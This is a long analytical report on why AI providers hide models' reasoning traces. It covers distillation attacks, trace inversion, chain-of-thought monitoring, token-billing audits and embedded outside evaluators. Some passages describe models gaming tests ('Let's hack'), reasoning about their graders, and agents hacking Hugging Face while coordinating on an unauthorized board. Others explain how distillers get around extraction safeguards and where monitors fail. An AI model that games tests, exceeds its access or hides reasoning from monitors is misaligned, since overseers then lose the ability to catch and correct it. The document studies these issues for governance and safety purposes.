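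Anthropic's figures are more relevant because they concern real campaigns. In October Anthropic wrote that early evidence suggested a reduction of around 90% to 99% in the data that distillers harvested. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the underlying measure, the number of reasoning tokens extracted, as "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Because this measure covers only reasoning, a distiller who gave up on traces and collected ordinary answers instead would count as a complete success for the safeguards.

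The range is also wide, since a 90% cut leaves ten times as much as a 99% cut. If exchanges had also fallen by 90%, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would still have involved 15 million exchanges, almost as many as all three February campaigns combined.

A more basic problem is that Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) accordingly describes the result as a drop in suspected extraction. As a hypothetical example, suppose detected extraction fell from 1,000 million tokens a month to 50 million, a cut of 95%, while attackers who changed their methods raised undetected extraction from 100 million to 400 million. Total extraction would then have fallen from 1,100 million to 450 million, a cut of 59%. New defenses give attackers a strong reason to change methods, so the drop in detected extraction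 probably overstates the drop in the total.

A large real reduction is still plausible. Replay gave distillers complete traces cheaply and almost every time until the providers blocked it. A comparison with a summer when replay worked should therefore show a steep fall.

*Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic also says its protections are about as robust as those that keep Claude from helping to make biological weapons. That indicates how seriously the company takes the problem, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate from it.

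### What honest developers pay

If a false-alarm rate below 0.1% refers to legitimate requests, a business that sends a million requests a month could lose up to 1,000 of them, and might still be charged for each. Losses would be higher for customers whose requests resemble an extraction campaign, such as a research group that asks a model to explain thousands of solutions in detail, or perhaps a company that tests its own product by sending near-identical prompts in bulk. An airline assistant that answers questions about baggage would rarely be affected.

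Preserved thinking creates a different problem because it rejects edits whatever the developer's reason for making them. Programs may shorten old messages, insert reminders for the model, or change its tools partway through a task. Anthropic accepts that these uses are legitimate and offers replacements, though the two main ones are still in beta. One is a compaction feature that summarizes older turns and leaves the latest ones untouched, and the other lets developers add or remove tools without editing what came before.

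Developers who would rather not change their software can let the API discard the reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, presumably because Claude has to redo the reasoning, and recommends it only as a stopgap. Moving a conversation to an unlinked account has the same effect. A program that does stop editing earlier messages can reuse cached prompts more often, which makes responses faster and cheaper.

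Users of Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to do anything. Independent developers have to do the work, and some of them sell tools that compete with Claude Code. A defence against one group of rivals therefore makes more work for another, though nothing suggests that Anthropic designed the check for this purpose.

Some defences could affect honest customers without their knowing. According to eSecurity Planet, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA recommend in their warning about distillation that providers who suspect a malicious user make targeted changes to their responses, so that the text is less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected would get a worse answer with no error message to explain it. The benefit is also uncertain. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences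 that seem to work straight after distillation fail once the attacker trains the student model further.

### Moving to the least protected provider

If one provider makes extraction difficult, attackers may go elsewhere. The best evidence is Anthropic's account of Zhipu, which wanted to copy a leading model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It first tried Claude Fable, but Fable's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

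This is a single case, reported by the company whose safeguards it favours, and those safeguards restricted hacking help and had no direct connection with hidden reasoning. But the same logic applies to hidden reasoning. Anthropic's figure of 90% to 99% covers only Claude, and OpenAI's test results cover only GPT models, so both could be accurate while the total reasoning that distillers collect across the industry falls by much less. The Zhipu case also shows that the weak point can be an older model from the same provider.

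Switching to a less protected model sets an attacker back if that model is also less capable, as Opus 4.6 presumably was, but hardly does so when two companies' best models are about equally good and only one is well defended.

Providers share information to defend against extraction campaigns. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and it used other companies' observations to support its February attributions. Johnson reports that OpenAI shared what it learned about the July campaign with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, and that it said other companies' models had the same vulnerability.

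Shared indicators are most useful for things that an attacker can't easily replace, such as a technique that works on several providers' models. A list of fraudulent accounts goes out of date within hours. Sharing could also spread mistakes, since if one company wrongly flags a developer, others might become suspicious too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) aims to raise awareness of distillation without discouraging legitimate use, but a quick way to appeal would matter more to a wrongly flagged developer than any general assurance.

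## How much hiding the trace protects against copying

Even if providers blocked every attempt to extract reasoning, a rival developer could still collect a model's answers, and often its reasoning summaries, and train a student model on those. Hiding the trace protects against copying only if the student learns much less from these than it would from the full trace. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found in tests that full traces give a student a real advantage. Academic researchers have found that much of this advantage can disappear if the rival does more with the answers and summaries than train on them.

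### What a student loses without the trace

Anthropic's test, published in October 2026, used SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real bugs in software projects. Students that learned from the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while those that learned from summaries scored 71.8%. The students given summaries therefore failed 44% more often (28.2% versus 19.6%).

How much copying hiding the traces prevents depends on the student model's score before training. If it had scored 50%, the summaries would have given it 21.8 of the 30.4 points that the full traces gave, or 72% of the benefit. If it had scored 70%, they would have given it only 17%. The gap between summaries and full traces is 8.6 points either way, so hiding the traces would have blocked 28% of the benefit in the first case and 83% in the second.

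OpenAI's November 2026 comparison covered coding and defensive security work. According to O’Shei, student models trained on exact traces beat those trained on high-level summaries, and the comparison included a small amount of reinforcement learning after the initial training. OpenAI uses the result to argue that protecting exact traces matters especially for cybersecurity.

An academic test, *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), appears to show a much larger effect. Jiang tried nine ways of altering the responses of a teacher model, Qwen3-14B, to make them less useful for training a smaller student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, and only in mathematics. The student's score on the competition problems of MATH500 fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, while its score on short programming problems rose slightly, from 91.5% to 93.9%.

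But this experiment removed more than commercial providers do. Jiang had switched off the teacher's separate reasoning mode, so the defense deleted the working from the teacher's visible solutions. Commercial models still show that working. The defense also cut the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't make a right answer wrong, so the procedure probably either corrupted many answers or made the teacher answer without working through the problems.

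The student doesn't seem to have learned any mathematics from the complete solutions either. Two other research groups measured the same student model at about 71% on MATH500 before any extra training, higher than the 67.8% it scored after training on solutions from Jiang's undefended teacher. The fall to 31.4% therefore shows how badly training on bare answers can damage a student that already works through problems in steps. A rival who noticed the damage would not train on bare answers.

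### Filling in the missing reasoning

A rival can also have another model write the reasoning that the provider withheld. This is trace inversion, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. Some models publish their traces, so there are many examples in which the question, the reasoning and the answer are all known. An inversion model learns from these to write the reasoning that would connect a given question to a given answer. For each example, its training penalty is:

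penalty = −log p(t | x, b, y)

The inversion model learns to predict the real trace from the question, the summary and the answer. During training, its penalty shrinks as it assigns the real trace a higher probability. A second version leaves out the summary, for services that don't provide one. Once trained, the model can write a trace for a question whose real trace is hidden.

The new trace does not have to match the hidden one to teach a student model. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on DeepSeek-R1, which shows its reasoning. Inverted traces scored about 0.25 against the real ones on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word order. Two traces that another DeepSeek model wrote independently for the same problem scored about 0.20 against each other, so inversion recovers little of the original wording.

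The main test targeted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues trained two small students, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on different kinds of text and gave them MATH500 and JEEBench, a set of questions from India's engineering entrance exam. The inversion model in these results had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces:

| Text the student learned from | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench |
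|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 42.1% | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| Its answers and summaries | 16.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Traces inverted from its answers and summaries | 52.4% | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 59.6% | 72.2% | 43.7% |

The paper highlights that Llama scored 52.4% with inversion but 16.4% when trained directly on the summaries. This comparison shows that the same answers and summaries can be nearly worthless or quite useful to a rival, depending on how the rival uses them. But it exaggerates how much the student learned, because Llama had scored 42.1% before any training. Inversion raised that score by about 10 points, while training directly on the summaries cut it by more than half.

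As the last row shows, Llama learned more from DeepSeek-R1's openly available traces than from anything derived from GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen did somewhat better with the inverted traces than with R1's on MATH500, but no better on JEEBench. A rival with access to R1's traces would therefore have gained little by copying GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two models are about equally capable, and they expect inversion to help most when the target is much stronger than any model whose traces the rival can get.

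They also tested that case, with R1 as the target and a far weaker model as the source of example traces. On JEEBench, R1's real traces raised Qwen's score from 28.3% to 43.7%. Traces inverted from R1's answers and summaries raised it to 36.3%, about half that gain. Traces inverted from the answers alone raised it only to 29.7%. Llama gained as much from traces inverted from answers and summaries as from real ones, but nothing from traces inverted from answers alone.

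For a provider with a clear lead, the summary may reveal much of what hiding the trace was meant to protect. Providing summaries only on request, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, limits casual collection but won't stop a rival who asks for them. Withholding summaries would probably protect more, but it would also take them away from every customer who reads them.

Training on inverted traces did little to improve programming. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competition-style coding, Qwen scored 28.9% both before and after training on inverted GPT-5.4 mini traces, and Llama's score fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the inverted traces were written in a style better suited to mathematics. R1's real traces didn't help Llama with programming either, so these results don't show that hiding traces protects coding skill from being copied.

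### Training the student further

Most of these results come from students tested right after they were trained on the teacher's text. A developer trying to build a competitive model would probably then train the student with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. Javaheri and colleagues argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that testing before this stage can make a defense look much better than it is.

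In the first comparison, reinforcement learning alone nearly always beat distillation alone on mathematics, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Distillation was better at raising the chance that a student model would solve a problem at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning was better at making it succeed on the first try.

This explains how an early gap can close. Suppose a student solves a hard problem in 20% of attempts after learning from full traces, and in 5% after learning from summaries. The gap would be large on an immediate test, but both students sometimes find a correct solution. Further training can reinforce those solutions and may bring both students close to 100%. If the student trained on summaries never found a correct solution, the training would have none to reinforce.

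Javaheri and colleagues first tested this on antidistillation sampling, a defense that alters a teacher's choice of words to make its output less useful to a student. They applied it at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The defense made students worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, though, students trained under the two milder versions almost caught up with a student whose teacher had no defense. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher itself performed very badly. Even the mildest version would probably reduce the teacher's quality too much for a provider to find it worth using.

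They then had a weak model expand each summary and answer into a longer trace, and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the results. In a test with an open teacher model, whose real traces were available for comparison, the student trained on expanded summaries at first did worse than the one trained on real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two performed essentially the same on the two harder sets of problems, and both did better than a student that had skipped distillation. On an easier set, training on expanded summaries sometimes made the student forget more of what it already knew.

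The pattern was similar when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers had obtained those models' full traces with a version of the replay attack, which they had disclosed to the companies, so they could compare the traces with the expanded summaries. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the traces and students trained on the summaries performed about equally well. Google had already blocked replay, so the researchers could test only the expanded summaries for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

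These experiments are closer to what a rival developer would do, but the students were very small. The researchers could not afford reinforcement learning on models with more than 3 billion parameters, whereas a real rival would probably train one many times larger. This difference could matter a great deal, because a small student may lose nothing when a summary omits details it couldn't have used, while a larger student might have learned from them. The experiments also used only mathematics problems, where a program can easily check answers and give the student feedback.

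### Copying what an agent does

Agents also leak information through their actions, which users can often see. When an agent repairs software, it opens files, runs tests and edits code, and each action shows something about how it approached the task. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) found in *CoT-Proxy* that a student model can learn from these actions without seeing any of the reasoning between them. The student then acts more like the teacher but reasons in its own style.

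On AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps, a student model with 4 billion parameters solved 7% of tasks before training. It solved 18% after learning only from the actions of Qwen3.6-27B, and 35% when the training also included short summaries of that model's reasoning. It solved 48% after learning from the visible outputs and API summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose reasoning is hidden. Learning from GPT-5.6 Luna also raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 3% to 28%.

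This result is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that hiding traces prevents the copying of agent skills. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding on the same benchmark, because a student can learn a lot from actions and summaries and still learn more from full traces. The two students also started at very different levels. Going from 3% to 28% may require mostly basic habits that are visible in the actions, such as running the tests after a change, while the improvement from 72% to 80% may depend on judgments that appear only in the reasoning.

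### Rewriting the text and adapting to it

Providers could leave some reasoning visible but rewrite it so that a model trained on it learns less. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) aim to make traces worse as training material and to add a watermark that could later show that a rival had used them. If rewriting made traces less useful for training without making them misleading or hard to read, providers could show users more of a model's reasoning without helping rivals as much.

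Simple rewriting does not seem to prevent copying. In Jiang's tests, paraphrasing the teacher's responses hardly affected the student, and the heaviest paraphrasing slightly raised the student's mathematics score. The paraphrasing also introduced mistakes into the teacher's code, lowering the teacher's score on programming problems by 9% to 12%. Earlier work had found that students can learn from traces whose words are lightly scrambled, so a defense has to change more than wording.

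Putting wrong answers into some responses worked no better. When Jiang replaced 30% of the responses with plausible mistakes, the teacher's mathematics score fell by 23.5% and the student's by less than 2%, so a provider doing this would have harmed its customers much more than its rival.

The rival in Jiang's study was also naive, asking each question once and training on every response. A rival who knew about the defense could adapt to it, for instance by checking answers and discarding the wrong ones, which is fairly easy in mathematics and programming. *The Distillation Game* (2026), by Youssef Allouah and colleagues, studies rivals that adapt in this way and defenses against them. Javaheri and colleagues count this paper among the studies that tested students before any reinforcement learning, so even a defense that held up against an adaptive rival there might fail after the student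 goes through that training.

A rival can also adapt through trace inversion, ignoring the rewritten reasoning and constructing new reasoning from the answers, as Zhang and colleagues note. To stop this, the provider would have to withhold or corrupt the correct answers that customers are paying for. This also limits how much a provider can remove from summaries and visible solutions, since a researcher who asks for a proof needs its steps as much as a rival does.

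The watermark may be more useful than the attempt to spoil the text. It could give outsiders evidence of copying that they can check, which the public accusations against Chinese developers have lacked, though it would not prevent the copying itself. However, a rival may accidentally destroy the mark. Watermarks often fail when someone rephrases the text, and nobody yet knows whether they survive inversion and further training.

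### Why the results differ

The results conflict most directly on whether further training closes the gap. Full traces still did better in OpenAI's comparison, which included light reinforcement learning, while Javaheri and colleagues found almost no difference after theirs. More reinforcement learning might have closed OpenAI's gap, or the gap might have persisted because the work was harder to learn by trial and error. A mathematics student can attempt a problem many times and check each result instantly, but an agent working on a large piece of software may take hours over one attempt and learn only at the end that something went wrong. Each success then takes much more work, and a trace showing how the teacher avoided dead ends could save many failed attempts.

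The kind of task may also explain the mixed results on programming. Jiang suggests that students can learn to code without traces because the code itself shows how the problem was solved. This is plausible for the short functions in that test, though the student had little room to get worse or better at 91.5%. It is less plausible for SWE-bench, where a long search through the project may end in a repair of only two lines, which reveal very little about how the model found the fault. The model's actions during the search reveal more, which may be why Kopiczko and colleagues' student could still learn from a closed teacher.

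Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Comparing a student model trained on raw summaries with one trained on full traces can overstate how well summaries protect against copying, because raw summaries can do a student more harm than good. A rival can expand the summaries first, at little cost compared with the rest of the training. To measure how well its summaries protect its model, a company should expand them as a rival could, then use them to train a student as large as the ones its competitors train.

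Hiding the trace can delay copying even when the final scores are equal, and a score recorded at the end of training can't measure that delay. In the example above, the student trained on summaries succeeds once in 20 attempts instead of once in 5, so when reinforcement learning begins it would need about four times as many attempts for each success, which takes more time and money. Anthropic describes the main attraction of distillation as reaching similar capabilities for a fraction of the development time and cost. A defense could therefore be worthwhile if it delayed a competitor by three months, even if the competitor eventually built an equally good model.

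The available evidence suggests that hiding the trace makes copying somewhat slower or less complete, because full traces are better training material than summaries, especially for difficult software work. A rival can still learn a great deal without the full trace. The protection could be larger for the strongest models, since the academic tests used small student models and mostly weaker teacher models, but only the providers have published results for models close to that level.

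### From copying to misuse

Providers argue that copying is dangerous because a copy has much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Hiding traces prevents misuse only if the traces would give the copy a dangerous ability that it wouldn't gain from answers, summaries or its own training. The copy's developer would also have to release it with weak safeguards, and someone would have to use it to do harm that other available models wouldn't have made possible.

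Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that illicitly copied models were "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. By October it was stating that companies had released such models without safeguards to match their abilities. The Frontier Model Forum says only that such copying may lead to misuse.

A copied model will probably lose safeguards, because many of them never appear in the text that a rival collects. Request filters and account bans operate outside the model, and a rival who gathers thousands of worked programming solutions will collect very few refusals. But the rival can add its own safeguards, and a developer that copied nothing could leave them out. Weak safeguards in a copied model therefore don't prove that copying caused the problem. A better test would compare the copied model with a similar one that the same developer trained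 without the copied text, measuring how much dangerous help each could give and how often it refused to give it.

The national security case has a similar gap. CNAS (2026) reports that Chinese security agencies use models from DeepSeek and other companies in mass surveillance and in modernizing the armed forces. In one example, a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek. This is good evidence that the Chinese state uses Chinese models, but it doesn't show how much worse those models would have been without copied text, or how much of the difference came from reasoning traces. DeepSeek's reliance on American models is also disputed. Javaheri and colleagues recount that DeepSeek rebutted the early accusations about its R1 model, but similar accusations returned in 2026.

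The Zhipu case comes closest to linking copying with a specific danger, because Anthropic says hacking skill was what the company wanted to copy. To connect that attempt to an attack, investigators would still have to trace the attack to the resulting model and show that an older or freely available model could not have carried it out.

People also misuse the original models. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes hackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. One espionage operation, which Anthropic linked to the Russian state, targeted more than 20 organizations, including government ministries and embassies. Criminals connected with the ShinyHunters group used AI to speed up data theft and extortion, in one case running attacks for about three weeks with a stolen API key. None of these hackers needed a copy of Claude, so hiding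 its reasoning did not stop them.

These cases also give the best reason to worry about copies. Anthropic could see what the hackers were doing, and it says it disrupted the activity in every case. If the hackers had run a copied model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no account to ban and no requests to examine. The same is true of any capable model that people can download, even if its developer never copied anything. Copying makes this worse to the extent that it brings dangerous abilities to such models sooner. That again depends on the delay, which nobody has measured.

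A provider can protect against a specific danger more directly by restricting the help its model gives. The limits on cybersecurity requests that frustrated Zhipu would also have applied to a criminal trying to use Claude Fable directly. Javaheri and colleagues, who doubt most defenses against copying, consider such restrictions sensible. They block some legitimate security work but don't affect the model's help with mathematics or ordinary programming. Hiding the trace, by contrast, withholds the reasoning behind every answer, including the great majority that could never help anyone attack a computer.

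## Who can check reasoning that users cannot see

The airline that pays for a model's reasoning cannot read it, and neither can the passengers it affects. The provider can read it, and argues for keeping it secret partly because its own monitors would learn less from the reasoning if the public could read it too.

### Why an unpolished trace helps monitors

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and independent organizations contributed to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains that a trace nobody has trained to look good may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Models exploiting a flaw in a test, for example, have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A monitor, an automated system that reads traces and flags suspicious ones, can catch this in time for the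 provider to block the action.

On hard problems, a model can't easily do all its reasoning without writing some of it down. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which can run only a limited number of computing steps in a row for each token. To work through a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On easier problems, it may write out its reasoning without needing to, which makes monitoring less dependable. Even on hard problems, the written reasoning may show only the harmless part of the work.

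Korbak and colleagues considered letting users read reasoning traces and report problems. They warned that this could backfire, because providers would face pressure to train the traces to "look safe" and avoid legal or reputational trouble, making the traces less informative to monitors. OpenAI had given much the same reason in 2024 for hiding o1's reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues, who included several OpenAI researchers, did not recommend for or against showing traces to users.

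Their caution seems right, because the warning is about how companies will behave, not how models will. A provider could publish its traces and still refuse to shape them through training, though it might find that hard to keep up after users share a few embarrassing screenshots. Training can also change hidden traces. A provider may reward shorter reasoning to save money, and training that makes answers look better can change the trace too, since the same network produces both.

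Attackers can also learn from a visible trace how a model's safeguards reach their decisions. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this risk among providers' reasons for hiding the trace.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that the newest models can do more without writing anything down, which makes their traces less useful to any reader. It also reports that developers can train a model to keep its trace informative, and that this worked whether or not the trace had already deteriorated. If the gains last, a provider might be able to show its traces and use this training to offset the pressure to tidy them. Researchers have not yet established how well the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

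Outsiders also need to know whether the provider's monitors work. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning and publish the results in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. A provider could publish these results without revealing any traces, but outsiders then couldn't repeat the measurement.

### What users, developers and researchers lose

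The passenger can't find out what a hidden trace contains about their illness, or whether it affected the refund decision. Panfilov and colleagues argue that this makes privacy violations undetectable by design. A summary helps only a little, because the blocks the team decoded held about five times as much reasoning as the summaries providers returned.

Developers lose an early warning when the trace is hidden. O'Shei, who builds AI systems, writes that the trace is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and that without it a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices. The airline can still check each action, but by then its agent may be about to delete a booking. OpenAI's own interest in monitoring traces supports O'Shei's complaint.

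The provider can monitor traces for its customers, but it may not look for the failures that matter to them. If an agent misreads a fare rule and refunds the wrong passengers, the airline has a serious problem, but a monitor built to detect sabotage might not flag it. O'Shei offers no measurements, so it isn't clear how many failures a developer would catch with the full trace but miss with a summary.

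Independent researchers lost most of their evidence about the strongest models. When replay briefly made hidden reasoning readable in the summer of 2026, they could check old hypotheses against real traces. Some traces showed a model reasoning about its grader, and in one the model reached its answer before it began working through the problem. Panfilov and colleagues also looked for signs of copying by having Moonshot's Kimi-K3 continue from the opening of a decoded Claude trace. Both its reasoning and its answer shifted toward Claude's style, which did not happen with other models. Outsiders need this kind of evidence to assess the providers' accusations, though it doesn't prove that Moonshot trained on Claude's reasoning.

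Panfilov and colleagues go further and argue that encrypting the reasoning protected vendors by putting users at risk. Encryption made copying harder, but it also left passwords in published logs and let strangers plant instructions that nobody could see. However, the providers have since fixed the flaw without revealing the reasoning, and visible reasoning would have put the same passwords into the logs as plain text.

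Having the provider bind an encrypted block addresses the complaint about strangers but not the one about users, because developers still can't inspect the block, whereas they can clean plain text. Panfilov and colleagues leave open whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all.

### Checking a bill for text the customer cannot read

Customers pay for every hidden token and have to trust the provider's count. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, and cites a reasoning test in which a single run of OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. A dishonest provider could report tokens the model never wrote, or pad the reasoning with filler. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this token inflation, and argues that any audit has to work without access to the full reasoning. Neither paper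 shows that any company is cheating.

CoIn relies on a trusted auditor who never sees the whole trace. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and turns each token into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that represents the token and the block around it. It then combines the fingerprints into one short value, called the root, using a hash function H. For four fingerprints, f₁ to f₄, the calculation is:

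root = H( H(H(f₁), H(f₂)), H(H(f₃), H(f₄)) )

The provider gives the auditor the root, which commits the provider to one set of fingerprints. If the auditor asks for f₁, the provider has to supply it along with H(f₂) and the combined hash of the other two. The auditor then recalculates the root and checks that it matches. Each check on a trace of 4,096 tokens needs only 12 extra hashes. A provider that billed 5,000 tokens for a trace of 3,000 would fail when the auditor asked for token 4,000.

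The provider could still fill the gap with junk tokens, so CoIn also scores whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. It detected up to 94.7% of inflated bills, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fake. If audits were independent, five would catch a provider who faked 10% of the tokens at least once about 92% of the time, though this would be useful only if honest bills rarely failed the audit.

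Hoque and colleagues tested CoIn and two other audits against providers that knew how the audits worked:

| Audit | What it checks | Average inflation it missed |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the submitted reasoning looks relevant | Up to 1,469% |
| PALACE | Whether the count is plausible for the question and answer | Up to 247% |
| A statistical test | Whether counts for visible traces add up over many requests | 51% |

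At the highest rate, an honest bill of $100 would become $1,569. A stricter version of CoIn that rejected exact repeats still missed inflation of up to 985%. CoIn can show that the provider committed to a relevant-looking text of a certain length, but not that the model wrote that text while answering the question.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) introduced PALACE, which trains a model to estimate how much reasoning an answer needed. Two traces of very different lengths can lead to the same answer, so the estimate has to allow a wide margin. The 247% figure also assumes that the provider supplies the data used to train the auditor's model and tampers with it. With independent data, a provider could still raise the estimate by about 30% by rewording its answers.

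The 51% figure matters most for the debate over secrecy, because in that test the customer could read the entire trace. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so even a reader with the full text can't be sure of the token count. Publishing the reasoning would make large frauds easier to spot, but it wouldn't guarantee an accurate bill.

Hoque and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs evidence the provider doesn't control. Secure hardware could count the tokens and sign a receipt, which would be enough to verify the count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, the provider could still feed padding into the counter, so the receipt would also have to prove that the model generated those tokens. Cryptographic proofs could do this in principle, but the researchers discuss them only as possible defenses, and their overhead at scale is unknown. A simpler improvement is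 for the auditor to choose its scoring model after the provider has committed to a trace. This cut the share of fabricated blocks that passed CoIn's check from 73% to at most 28%.

None of these audits would catch a model that really writes 10,000 tokens when 1,000 would have been enough, because the bill would be accurate. The customer would have no way to see the waste.

### Letting selected outsiders read the trace

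Providers have given some outsiders access to hidden reasoning on agreed terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has probably had more of this access than any other outsider. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied raw traces from their most capable internal models. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. OpenAI also gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR (2026) said that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's write-up.

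That summer, OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on an unauthorized message board. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did and how they reasoned. According to the redaction statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text noted it. The evaluation group Apollo Research used the incident to argue in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need to work inside the company, because testing a finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development.

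Anthropic began such an arrangement in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

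METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than it had announced for the embedded team. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

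A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, writing that the missing information could accelerate other developers. White acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity justifies not publishing the report, but not withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. A finding based on hidden reasoning traces would raise the same problem, though this dispute isn't about such traces. Readers would have to trust the assessor instead of the provider, which is an improvement, but they still couldn't check the evidence.

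OpenAI announced a more limited program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms on reasoning. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can read raw reasoning traces from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce takes no payment for the work and says its access is not "employee-like".

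Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its controls, a question that bears directly on OpenAI's original reason for hiding traces. Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

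Mowshowitz welcomes the program but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

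| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning summary | Any customer who can request one sees a shortened account | The customer |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR saw raw traces | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR inside Anthropic | Six people have roughly the access of internal risk teams | METR, subject to redactions in set categories |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Its embedded staff see raw traces from a few models | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
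| Open-weight model | Anyone who runs it sees the full trace | Anyone |

Assessors can check the raw reasoning for warning signs that the provider missed or ignored, which is impossible from summaries alone. But these programs focus on misbehaving models, and their announced aims do not include checking the airline's bill or telling a passenger what a trace contains about them. They also depend on the provider's continued consent. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries starting in 2028. These audits need not involve reading any reasoning, though.

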